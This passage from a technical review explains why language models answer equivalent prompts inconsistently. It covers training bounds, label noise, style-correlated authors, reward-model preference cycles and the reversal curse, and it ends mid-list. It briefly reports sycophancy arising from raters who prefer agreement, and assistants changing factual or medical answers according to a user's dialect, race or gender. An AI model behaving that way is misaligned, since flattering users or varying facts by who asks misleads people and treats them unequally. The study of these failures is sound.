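With ε = 0.005, the model's answers to the two prompts differ by at most 0.1 on average when C is 1. The limit rises to 0.32 when C is 10 and to 1 when C is 100. A limit of 1 is useless because no distance can exceed 1. A prompt that never occurs in training has no finite C. The limit can also be useless if ε is an average over all kinds of text. If the relevant answers make up only 1% of the text, the excess loss on them could be 0.5 even when the average is 0.005.

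The bound applies to averages, so the answers in an individual pair can still contradict each other severely. Suppose the ideal answer gives "yes" a probability of 100% for both wordings, but the model gives it 100% for one and 10% for the other. The excess loss is 0 on the first and log 10 ≈ 2.3 on the second, an average of 1.15 for the pair. If the model is perfect everywhere else, an overall average of 0.005 allows about one such pair in 230. More generally, the share of pairs whose answers differ by t or more is at most 2ε/t². With ε = 0.005 and C = 1, up to 4% of pairs could differ by 50 percentage points or more.

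The argument also works for negation, after swapping yes and no in one answer. For entailment, it limits how far the premise's probability can exceed the conclusion's. But it assumes that the ideal answers satisfy the relation. If the ideal answers to two wordings differ by an average distance d, the limit is d + √(2ε), which is still d when the excess loss is zero.

### Noisy labels and local search

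Training can be "noisy" and "local" in several senses, and only some of them threaten consistency. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples to estimate how to change the parameters to lower the loss. A batch might include Anna's question about the Nile but not Ben's rewording, so one step can make the two answers less consistent. However, the average of this estimate over all possible batches equals the gradient of the full loss, so batch noise does not systematically favour one wording over another.

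Wrong labels are a different kind of noise. Suppose annotators accidentally flip a share η of all yes-or-no labels, regardless of wording. For a claim whose true probability is q, the prediction with the lowest loss becomes

η + (1 − 2η)q

If 10% of labels are flipped and q is 95%, the best prediction is 86% for every wording of the claim. The best prediction for the negation rises from 5% to 14%, so the two still add up to 100%. These label errors reduce accuracy but preserve agreement between rewordings and between a claim and its negation.

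Random label errors do not preserve every relation between answers. Suppose three candidates each have a one-third chance of winning a post. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the best prediction for each candidate becomes 36.7%, and the three add up to 110%. This doesn't contradict Predd and colleagues' result, because the flipped labels describe situations that could never occur, such as two candidates winning the same post. Label errors that depend on the wording harm consistency more, because they give two versions of the same question different targets.

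Pointwise training is local in that its loss scores one prompt at a time. The theorem and the bound show that this alone does not prevent consistency. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts the parameters, is local in a different way, because it takes small steps using only the slope of the loss at the current parameters. On a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, suitably small steps lead to the lowest value. But a neural network's loss is not convex, and no general theorem guarantees that training will reach the best parameters.

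*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studies calibration, which requires that answers given with 70% confidence be right 70% of the time. It groups sampled answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. A model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its most likely answer. The paper assumes that pretraining already makes such easy improvements. It therefore predicts calibration whenever a model can easily work out, before it starts to answer, how likely it is to give each answer.

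The experiments covered models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Models that had only been pretrained were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, although they had not been trained for calibration. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning and reasoning step by step before answering each broke this calibration. The theory is partly conjecture, because only one of its three steps has a full proof.

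By the same reasoning, training should remove a conflict between two wordings if the model can easily recognise that they ask the same thing. Calibration does not guarantee consistency. Suppose half the claims in a test are true, and a model judges every claim correctly and with certainty in English but gives each one a 50% chance of being true in Russian. The model is perfectly calibrated in both languages, but its answers are inconsistent between them.

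### Regular data, an expressive model and wide coverage

Pres and colleagues argue for training on groups of prompts, but they concede that pointwise training at scale may produce consistent answers if the process that generates the data has certain regularities, the model is expressive enough, and the training data covers enough cases. In the bound, regular data can make the ideal answers agree, an expressive model can make ε small, and wide coverage keeps C small.

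*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tests the value of coverage in physics by training networks to predict how colliding objects move. If the whole scene is rotated, the correct prediction rotates with it. One network had this symmetry built into its design, and the other was a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models. When training data was limited, the network with built-in symmetry predicted better. But the standard network largely caught up when it trained for long enough on randomly rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the scenes, each with its own correct answer. This is pointwise training with wide coverage, much like training a language model on many wordings of each question.

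When both networks had practically unlimited data, built-in symmetry still lowered the error by a similar factor at every computing budget tested. Coverage could therefore replace built-in symmetry, but it needed more computation to reach the same error. Coverage is also easier to achieve in physics, where a program can generate every rotation exactly, than in language, where a rewording may change the meaning.

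Learned symmetry can also weaken on unfamiliar inputs. In image recognition, *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that more accurate models responded more consistently to shifted images. At equal accuracy, models designed for this symmetry were no more consistent than more flexible ones. But models were less consistent on test images than on training images, and the gap grew for images unlike the training data.

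Pres and colleagues reply that developers have already used most of the text they can easily obtain, yet sycophancy and factual inconsistency remain common. This is a good reason to doubt that more text of the same kind will be enough. It is weaker evidence against pointwise training in general, because the physics experiment improved coverage just by transforming existing examples. Pres and colleagues also acknowledge that building structure into models has often brought limited gains compared with scaling.

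### Do models process different wordings in the same way?

Training data needs to cover fewer wordings of a question if the model handles different wordings with the same internal components, because training on one wording then also changes the answers to the others. Researchers look for this sharing in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and in its circuits (the components and connections responsible for a particular behaviour).

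Much of this work compares languages. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises an account in which a model maps a prompt into a space of concepts shared across languages, processes the concepts, and maps the result into the output language. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found support for this account in Llama 3.1 8B. When the model was asked for the opposite of a word in several languages, some of the neurons it used tracked the language and others tracked the word's meaning in any language. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how much English sentences and their Mandarin translations activate the same concepts. The overlap was close to zero in GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English, and higher in multilingual Llama and Qwen models.

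Language models process grammar with components that are only partly shared across languages. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied verb endings in 29 languages and five families of models. They ran a model on a prompt with one subject, such as "I", but replaced the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) with its output for another subject, such as "she". They measured how much this moved the prediction towards the second subject's verb ending. The heads that mattered were similar across languages whose verbs change with the subject, but there was much less overlap for languages such as Chinese, whose verbs do not. They kept only prompts that the models answered correctly, so the results do not show what happens when answers conflict.

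There is also some evidence that different wordings of a query in one language share parts of their circuits. *Query Circuits* (2025) traced a 500-connection circuit for each wording of one randomly selected query and found 66 connections that appeared in every circuit. This suggests a small common core, but the result covers only one query.

Even when a model uses the same components to form a judgement, it can express that judgement in conflicting ways. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models that graded texts, either on a scale from 1 to 5 or with a label such as yes or no. Google's Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The paper found that the models used a common set of components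 to form a judgement in both formats, then separate components to turn it into an answer. In one grammar task, 3 of the 17 attention heads analysed in Gemma served both formats, 9 served only ratings and 5 served only labels. Rewording the instructions barely changed which components the models used. The inconsistency came mainly from the stage that turns the judgement into an answer.

*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models answer more consistently across languages when they map an entity's names in those languages to the same concept. Adding the English name to a question in another language made answers more accurate and more consistent. *PolyFact* (2026) cites studies that trace disagreements between languages to errors in mapping a prompt into the space the languages share or mapping an answer out of it, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily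 mean that the model lacks the knowledge.

Whether a model develops shared representations depends on the training data. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained models with about two million parameters on invented facts in two artificial languages. The models recalled over 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in, but recall in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Recall across languages was good only when a model developed shared representations early in training. Models tended to keep the languages separate when the language was easy to recognise and helped to predict the answer, as it would if Spanish texts mentioned Spanish cities more often.

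In these small models, recall across languages improved when more of the facts were stated in both languages. It also improved with more sentence patterns, when no single word identified the language. Neither ten times as many facts nor ten times as much training helped. Variety of expression mattered more than the amount of data, so a large dataset can still have poor coverage.

Other evidence suggests that what models learn is tied to familiar wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with probes, which are small classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The probes worked well on the original statements but less well on versions with typing errors, unusual word order, or translation into French and Spanish. The researchers retrained the probes on each altered set, so performance did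 not drop simply because old probes were applied to new text. However, negating the statements barely reduced the main probe's performance.

Larger models were not clearly better. Llama 3.1 70B showed the steepest decline with the main probe, although size seemed to help slightly when models were asked directly whether a statement was true. Many of the changes were stranger than ordinary rewordings, and Haller and colleagues note that natural paraphrases would have been a more realistic test. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found more general representations of truth in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on simple factual statements did better on exam questions than probes trained on those questions.

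Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if a network stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another. Their main example compares two small networks that draw the same skull. People evolved the first on a website by repeatedly choosing images they liked, and the researchers trained the second by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. The two pictures looked identical, but the evolved network represented the skull's symmetry once and used it for both sides, while the trained network built each side separately. Changing one connection in the evolved network typically altered the skull in an orderly way, such as opening its mouth, while changing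 one in the trained network distorted the picture.

The trained network's output was still as symmetrical as the original's because training had covered every point of the picture. A model's answers can therefore be consistent without shared representations if training covers every relevant prompt. Fractured representations become a problem where data is sparse and the model has to extend what it learned elsewhere.

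The hypothesis is much less certain for language models than for networks that each generate a single image. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 does not make this mistake. They suggest that it may have developed a general way of counting, or may only have learned more separate cases. Only a general method is likely to work for objects that rarely appear in sums in the training data.

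## When does the training signal itself favour inconsistent answers?

Pointwise training makes answers consistent only if the training targets are consistent. If the answers in the training data depend on how a question is worded, a model that learned the data perfectly would give different answers to equivalent questions.

Label errors are the simplest case. Suppose annotators label formally worded questions correctly 90% of the time, but skim casual ones and get only 70% right. For a claim that is certainly true, the prediction with the lowest loss is 90% for the formal question and 70% for the casual one. For a claim with a true probability of q, the best predictions are 0.1 + 0.8q and 0.3 + 0.4q, which differ by 0.2 × (2q − 1). The gap is widest when q is 0 or 1 and disappears when q is 0.5. More training cannot close it, because both predictions already minimise the loss.

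If a model has a 90% probability of answering yes to one wording of a question and 70% to another, it says yes to both at temperature zero, but its sampled answers conflict in 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of trials. If annotators got most casually worded questions wrong, the model's most likely answers would conflict too. Sycophancy can arise in a similar way when raters prefer agreement, because the best-scoring answer then depends on the user's stated opinion.

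### Two authors who disagree

Targets can also be inconsistent when annotators are careful, because people who write differently often believe different things. Dragonevskiy proved a theorem about this for the likelihood optimum, the model that exactly reproduces the conditional probabilities of its training text.

Suppose two authors each write half of a training text. One always says that the Nile is longer than the Amazon, and the other always says that it is not. The Nile author writes formally with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and casually otherwise, while the Amazon author writes casually with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and formally otherwise. The correlation between author and style is ρ, which is 0 if style is unrelated to author and 1 if style always identifies the author.

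Asked a formal question, the likelihood optimum says yes with the probability that a formal text comes from the Nile author. Bayes' rule gives this as

P(Nile author | formal) = ½ × (1 + ρ)/2 ÷ [½ × (1 + ρ)/2 + ½ × (1 − ρ)/2] = (1 + ρ)/2

The same calculation for a casual question gives (1 − ρ)/2. If ρ is 0.4, the model assigns the claim a probability of 70% in formal style and 30% in casual style. Its probabilities are coherent within each style, since the claim and its negation add up to 100%. But for any ρ above zero, the model contradicts itself across styles, and at temperature zero it would answer yes to Anna's formal question and no to a casual version.

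A trader can buy a bet on the claim at 0.30 in the casual style and sell the same bet at 0.70 in the formal style. The payouts cancel whichever river is longer, so the trader keeps 0.40. Dragonevskiy states this guaranteed profit as ρ, which is correct for one share traded each way. But the paper's definition limits the total stake to 1, and this trade has a total stake of 2, so the profit should be ρ/2, or 0.20. The error affects only the statement of the theorem, because Dragonevskiy's experiments do halve the gap.

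Predd and colleagues showed that coherent forecasts can always beat incoherent ones when every forecast is scored against the same facts. The theorem is consistent with this result because likelihood training scores formal answers against formal texts and casual answers against casual texts.

The gap is widest when the two authors contribute equally. If the Nile author wrote 90% of the text and neither author's habits of style changed, the two probabilities would be about 95% and 79%. Yes would then be the model's more likely answer in both styles, but the probabilities would still differ by 16 points.

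Dragonevskiy's measurements fit the theorem because the models were nearly coherent within a format but often inconsistent between formats. This is weak support, because the comparison between formats was exploratory and a model that knows less in one language would show the same pattern.

### Is it rational to let style change the answer?

Dragonevskiy considers the objection that the model is doing nothing wrong. In the training text, style is evidence about the author, so a model that ignored it would predict the text less well.

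How formally a user asks about the Nile is not evidence about its length. The text doesn't show which writer is right either, so the 70% is the probability that a formal writer will say the Nile is longer, not the probability that it is longer. Someone who relies on the answer needs the second probability, but the likelihood loss can't supply it because the loss doesn't specify which prompts a developer considers equivalent. Dragonevskiy therefore describes the defect as a mismatch between imitating a body of text and serving as an assistant, not as bad reasoning.

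This reply works only when the change in wording carries no evidence about the fact. In those cases, the objection justifies the different answers as text prediction but gives users no reason to accept them.

### More data and larger models

More text of the same kind does not help, because the theorem already describes a model that has learned the conditional probabilities exactly. A larger model may even pick up stylistic cues more accurately and so get closer to the inconsistent optimum. Text in which formal and casual writers agree more often would help, since it would lower ρ.

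Real models might still usefully depart from the optimum by favouring true statements over equally common false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. The main measure is the probability of the correct solution divided by the total probability of that solution and every wrong one the error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%.

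| Type of error in the training text | Share on the correct solution, 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| One false rule, applied consistently | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| Errors chosen by a digit visible in the problem | 43.1% to 44.7% |

The models partly filtered out random errors but reproduced a consistent false rule about as often as it occurred, and model size made no difference. When a visible digit determined which error appeared, the correct solution did even worse, though this may reflect lower confidence in general. These results support the theorem's premise, since an author's settled false belief resembles a consistent false rule. The one exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, where the correct version scored 55.6% at 86 million parameters. The errors did not depend on style, so the experiment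 does not test the theorem itself.

An experiment that did vary style gives some evidence against the theorem's prediction. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people, which gave one set of facts about each person in newspaper style and another in novel style. When tested on sentences written like a novel, the model favoured the newspapers' facts in 64.8% of tests, about the same as the 63.9% for plain sentences. A model that followed style closely would have favoured the novels' facts on the novel-style sentences.

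Although the averages were similar, the preference for the newspaper version changed greatly for some kinds of fact. When the test sentences changed from plain to novel style, it fell from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for university subjects. Style therefore still affected the answers, but not always in the direction the theorem predicts. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour the kinds of text that agree with most other text. In further experiments, they created new preferences of this kind by making one invented source agree with other texts more often than another did.

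### Later training

The theorem applies to training on the original mixture of authors. Fine-tuning on correct answers in every style sets new targets that agree with one another, so the optimal model for them is consistent. But fine-tuning covers only a small fraction of possible questions, so whether the model becomes consistent on the rest depends on how far the effects of fine-tuning generalise.

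In Dragonevskiy's experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B, gains in accuracy did not spread far enough to make answers consistent across formats. Control runs trained only on true answers raised accuracy on new facts from 55% to 83%, but the average profit across formats also rose, from 0.097 to 0.116. Another set of runs also pulled the probabilities of related claims towards the truth, with the same target for both formats, and ended with a profit of 0.137, which is an average gap of about 27 percentage points. Only runs with a cross-input term closed the gap substantially. These were short runs on a small model, so longer training on more varied questions might do better.

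Released assistants, which have had far more of this training, still answer differently depending on how the user writes. Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, used rule-based software to convert 279 factual questions from standard English into African American and Indian English. Claude Opus answered 60.2% of the standard versions correctly, compared with 52.3% of the African American English versions and 48.4% of the Indian English ones. The smallest model tested, with one billion parameters, showed no significant difference, but it got only about a fifth of the questions right in any version. The altered sentences may be harder to understand, so the drop in accuracy need not come from the model imitating different authors.

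Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used natural writing instead. They placed real conversations between people and chatbots before questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking, such as whether a symptom needs medical attention. In some subject areas, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave significantly different answers to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. With about 8,000 conversations, however, even a tiny shift in probability can be statistically significant. The conversations differed in both subject and style, so the study shows that irrelevant context affects the answers, but not that wording accounts for the whole effect.

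### A fixed assistant persona

In the theorem, style affects the answer only because it is evidence of who is writing. If the model always answered as one particular author, style would add no information, and both wordings would get the same answer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe assistants in roughly this way in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, though they are unsure how completely this explains a model's behaviour.

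Evidence suggests that training can change which kind of author a model imitates. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Alpaca, an early assistant, on truthful answers to questions that invite misconceptions. The share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on false answers lowered the automatic score to 10%. The examples contained no facts that could help with the new questions, so the model probably learned to answer like truthful writers in general. It may also have learned to favour "no", which is often the right answer in this test.

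A persona removes the inconsistency only if it has a settled view on the claim. Reliable writers disagree about the Nile, so a model told to answer like a reliable writer can still give different answers depending on the style of the prompt.

The persona must also stay the same from one prompt to the next. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how closely a model's activations matched its usual assistant character during conversations, and found that this depended most on the user's latest message. A prompt's wording can therefore shift the persona. These shifts may have little effect on factual answers, however. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that some models' personas drifted considerably during long coding sessions, but the drift barely affected answers to simple factual questions in nearly all the models tested.

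### Raters whose preferences form a cycle

Human feedback can set inconsistent targets even when every rater is consistent. Suppose three raters each rank a short, a detailed and a cautious answer to the same prompt.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | Short | Detailed | Cautious |
| Farid | Detailed | Cautious | Short |
| Grace | Cautious | Short | Detailed |

Two of the three prefer the short answer to the detailed one, two prefer the detailed answer to the cautious one, and two prefer the cautious answer to the short one. The majority's preferences form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same pattern to show that combining transitive rankings can produce a cycle.

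A free pairwise model, which predicts the preferred answer separately for each pair, has its lowest loss when it gives each majority favourite a probability of two-thirds. Perfect training therefore reproduces the cycle in the majority preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) found that pairwise models with enough dimensions learned such cycles in practice, while one limited to two dimensions did not. The cycles in that paper were built by comparing answers on a different quality for each pair, such as honesty or helpfulness.

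Most reward models cannot represent a cycle, because they give each answer a single score r. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Scores cannot reproduce a cycle, because the short answer would have to score higher than itself. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the scores can take any value, the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The scores therefore rank answers by their average win rate, as in the Borda count voting rule. Each answer here wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and a third with the other, an average of one half, so all three get the same score.

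The model then predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693 nats per comparison, while the free pairwise model reaches 0.637. Using a single score removes the contradiction by discarding the raters' judgments of these answers, which is a form of empty consistency.

Equal scores also create no incentive for the language model to change how it chooses among the three answers. Halpern and colleagues give the standard formula for the optimum, in which an answer's probability is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the score and β sets how strongly training follows it. If r is the same for all three answers, their relative probabilities stay the same, and so does any dependence on wording learned in earlier training.

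Conflicting feedback can also make a model's answers depend on wording where they didn't before. Suppose only Emma and Grace rate the answers to one wording of a prompt, and only Emma and Farid rate the answers to another. The short answer then has the highest average win rate for the first wording, and the detailed answer has the highest for the second. A reward model that treats the wordings alike would combine these ratings, but one that fits each prompt separately would favour the short answer for the first wording and the detailed answer for the second.

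Even when preferences contain no cycle, two ways of using the same feedback can conflict. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulated a population in which two-fifths ranked three options red, green, blue and three-fifths ranked them blue, red, green. A majority prefers blue to either alternative, but red has a higher average win rate (70%) than blue (60%). Training with a single score led to red almost every time, while a method based on pairwise majorities led to blue. A model trained both to judge pairs and to maximise a single score could therefore say that blue is better and still choose red.

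Developers can treat preference cycles as errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes correcting or giving less weight to the labels that create them, then fitting a Bradley–Terry model. This is sensible if the raters were careless, but otherwise it hides real disagreement. Nash learning, which works directly with pairwise preferences, would instead give each of the three answers in the example a probability of one-third. That represents the raters fairly, but two sampled answers would match only a third of the time.

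How often cycles occur depends on how people's rankings vary. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proved that, if there are no ties, a single score can match every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, and in the paper's simulation, about 6% of all ways to divide a population among these rankings produced a cycle.

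Cycles become much more likely as the number of answers, n, grows. Liu and colleagues proved that if at least three raters each pick a ranking at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A bound of the same form holds when some answers tend to rank higher than others, as long as their underlying appeal stays within fixed limits, but the constants then depend on the number of raters.

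In their model, a rater prefers x to y with probability λₓ/(λₓ + λᵧ), where λ measures an answer's appeal. If no two answers are equally appealing, a large enough group of raters will almost certainly rank every pair by appeal, and the cycles disappear. Many of the cycles that the theorem predicts for small groups are therefore sampling noise, which more raters would remove. But a population split evenly among the rankings of Emma, Farid and Grace would keep its cycle however many people a developer asked.

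## Why does a fact learned in one form fail to appear in another?

A model can give inconsistent answers even when its training data is consistent. If the data states a fact in only one way, the model may learn to complete that statement without learning to answer other questions about the same fact. The best-known example is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to give A when asked about B.

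### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. One fact was that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Thirty of the facts always appeared with the name first, and another 30 always appeared with the description first. Each fact appeared in about 30 phrasings. The researchers then asked the model questions in wordings that were not in the training data.

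| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The model had learned many of the facts, since it could answer new questions that kept the original order. When questions reversed the order, the model was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one. Changing the model's size, enlarging the dataset and adding other facts stated in both orders did not help.

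Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal information about individuals. But Meta's first Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

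If a model says that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but says it doesn't know who Pfeiffer's son is, it has a gap in its knowledge. It would contradict itself if it denied that Cruise is her son.

### What one training step changes

A model that predicts one token from another is enough to show how the curse arises. Suppose there are four tokens, Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan, and the text "Ada Ben" means that Ada shares a two-person office with Ben. The model stores a score s(i, j) for each pair of tokens, and the probability that j follows i is

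p(j | i) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

All scores start at zero, so every probability is 25%. Training on "Ada Ben" means adjusting the scores to raise log p(Ben | Ada). The derivative of this quantity is 1 − p(Ben | Ada) for the score s(Ada, Ben), and −p(j | Ada) for the other scores in Ada's row. It is zero for every score in the other rows. One gradient step of size 1 therefore gives these scores:

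| First token | Ada next | Ben next | Cleo next | Dan next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of Ben after Ada rises to 48%, while the probability of Ada after Ben stays at 25%. More training steps bring the first probability close to 100% but never change the second. Training on both "Cleo Dan" and "Dan Cleo" would not change it either, because that changes only the rows for Cleo and Dan. Examples of other pairs in both orders therefore cannot teach this model that sharing an office is mutual.

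Real models use the same parameters for many prompts, so a step on one prompt can affect the answers to others. If a small step of size η trains the answer y to prompt x, its effect on an answer y′ to another prompt x′ is approximately

change in log p(y′ | x′) ≈ η ∇log p(y | x) · ∇log p(y′ | x′)

Each gradient ∇ lists how strongly a log probability depends on each parameter. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large only if the two answers depend on the same parameters in similar ways. The formula does not depend on whether one statement implies the other.

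Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* that a model can learn a fact in one direction without learning the reverse, even though both directions use the same parameters. In their simplest model, each token is a random vector of length about 1, and the score for y after x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix that training adjusts. A training step that raises this score by about η changes the reverse score, yᵀΘx, by only about η(x · y)². Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so with 10,000 dimensions the reverse score typically changes by about η/10,000.

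They showed that training loss can become as small as desired while the loss on a reversed pair stays high, even if the training data includes every other pair in both orders. They proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer, under simplifying assumptions such as one-token names. In their experiments, a 24-layer transformer also did no better than random guessing on reversed pairs.

A loss function that treated both directions alike would cause other errors. Zhu and colleagues note that it could teach a model "tall is John" from "John is tall". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a valid reversal often needs a different relation. "Ada manages Ben" implies that Ben's manager is Ada, not that Ben manages Ada.

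### Attempts to overcome the curse

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, explain that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may never appear in both orders. Training models on each text both forwards and backwards, with names and other chosen phrases left intact, greatly improved their answers to reversed questions.

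Another approach is to change what the model predicts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing passages, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. To investigate why filling in blanks helps, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained BERT to fill in hidden words and Gemma 3 4B to reproduce a sentence after seeing a version with blanks. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, BERT scored 86.4% and Gemma 45.0%, while ordinary next-token training gave scores close to zero.

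Both scores fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. Filling in blanks therefore helped because it sometimes made the model produce the name from the description, which in effect trained the reverse direction too.

The models also appeared to store the two directions as separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model's activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear classifier could not reliably tell from the difference between two facts' activations whether the facts were reversals of each other, though a nonlinear link may still exist. If the two directions are separate, correcting a fact in one direction might not correct it in the other.

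In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a model to reverse some facts without training it on any reversed ones. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about 100 invented couples, such as that Alice's husband is Bob. They added sentences stating that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice and that the name of Bob is Bob. The added sentences give no information about who married whom, but they raised accuracy on questions such as "Who is Bob's wife?" from zero to about 50%.

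Their theory explains this using a simplified one-layer transformer. Many weight matrices fit the training data, but gradient descent tends towards one with a small nuclear norm, which favours matrices built from few independent patterns. When the training data contains only the forward facts, this matrix gives every possible wife the same score, but adding the extra sentences gives the correct wife the highest score. The proof represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so it assumes that the model already encodes the link between the two relations.

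In practice, the method is fragile. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% for one-token names to about 10% for three-token names. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the extra sentences. When these sentences took the form "The name of Alice is Alice" instead of mentioning her husband, the model never learned the reversals and often answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

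The same models can usually reverse a fact that is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of facts or put the same facts in its prompt. On the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly with the facts in its prompt, but almost always wrongly after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model tended to pick names that had appeared as answers in training, whatever the description.

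Lampinen and colleagues also tested syllogisms with invented words. For example, if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp. After fine-tuning, the model did somewhat better than chance, perhaps because it could guess some of the right conclusions from word associations alone. It did much better when the facts were in its prompt.

One proposed explanation for the difference is that the reversed fact is only implicit in the original sentence, and the model needs further computation to make it explicit. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can do this computation while it answers, because it can look back at the sentence from a question about either person. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the sentence as written but does not require it to work out what follows from the sentence.

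Data augmentation widens the training data's coverage by working out the consequences of facts before training and adding them as examples. Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to reword and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the whole dataset and asked what followed from each document when combined with the others. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original data and these inferences. On the celebrities, the fine-tuned model did about as well as when the facts were given in the prompt, and in many tests on a larger set of linked facts it did better.

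### Updating a fact and its consequences

Facts change, and developers may want to update a model without retraining it. Pres and colleagues include such updates in their definition of consistency, since changing one fact should also change the answers to every question that depends on it. For example, if a country gets a new prime minister, the answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse usually changes.

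Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, use a model's ability to reason about statements in a prompt to create such updates. Their method has three steps:

1. The model writes statements that follow from a starting statement and others that contradict it.
2. It estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the method selects the most probable set of truth values that respects these logical relations.
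3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the statements that the selected set marks as true.

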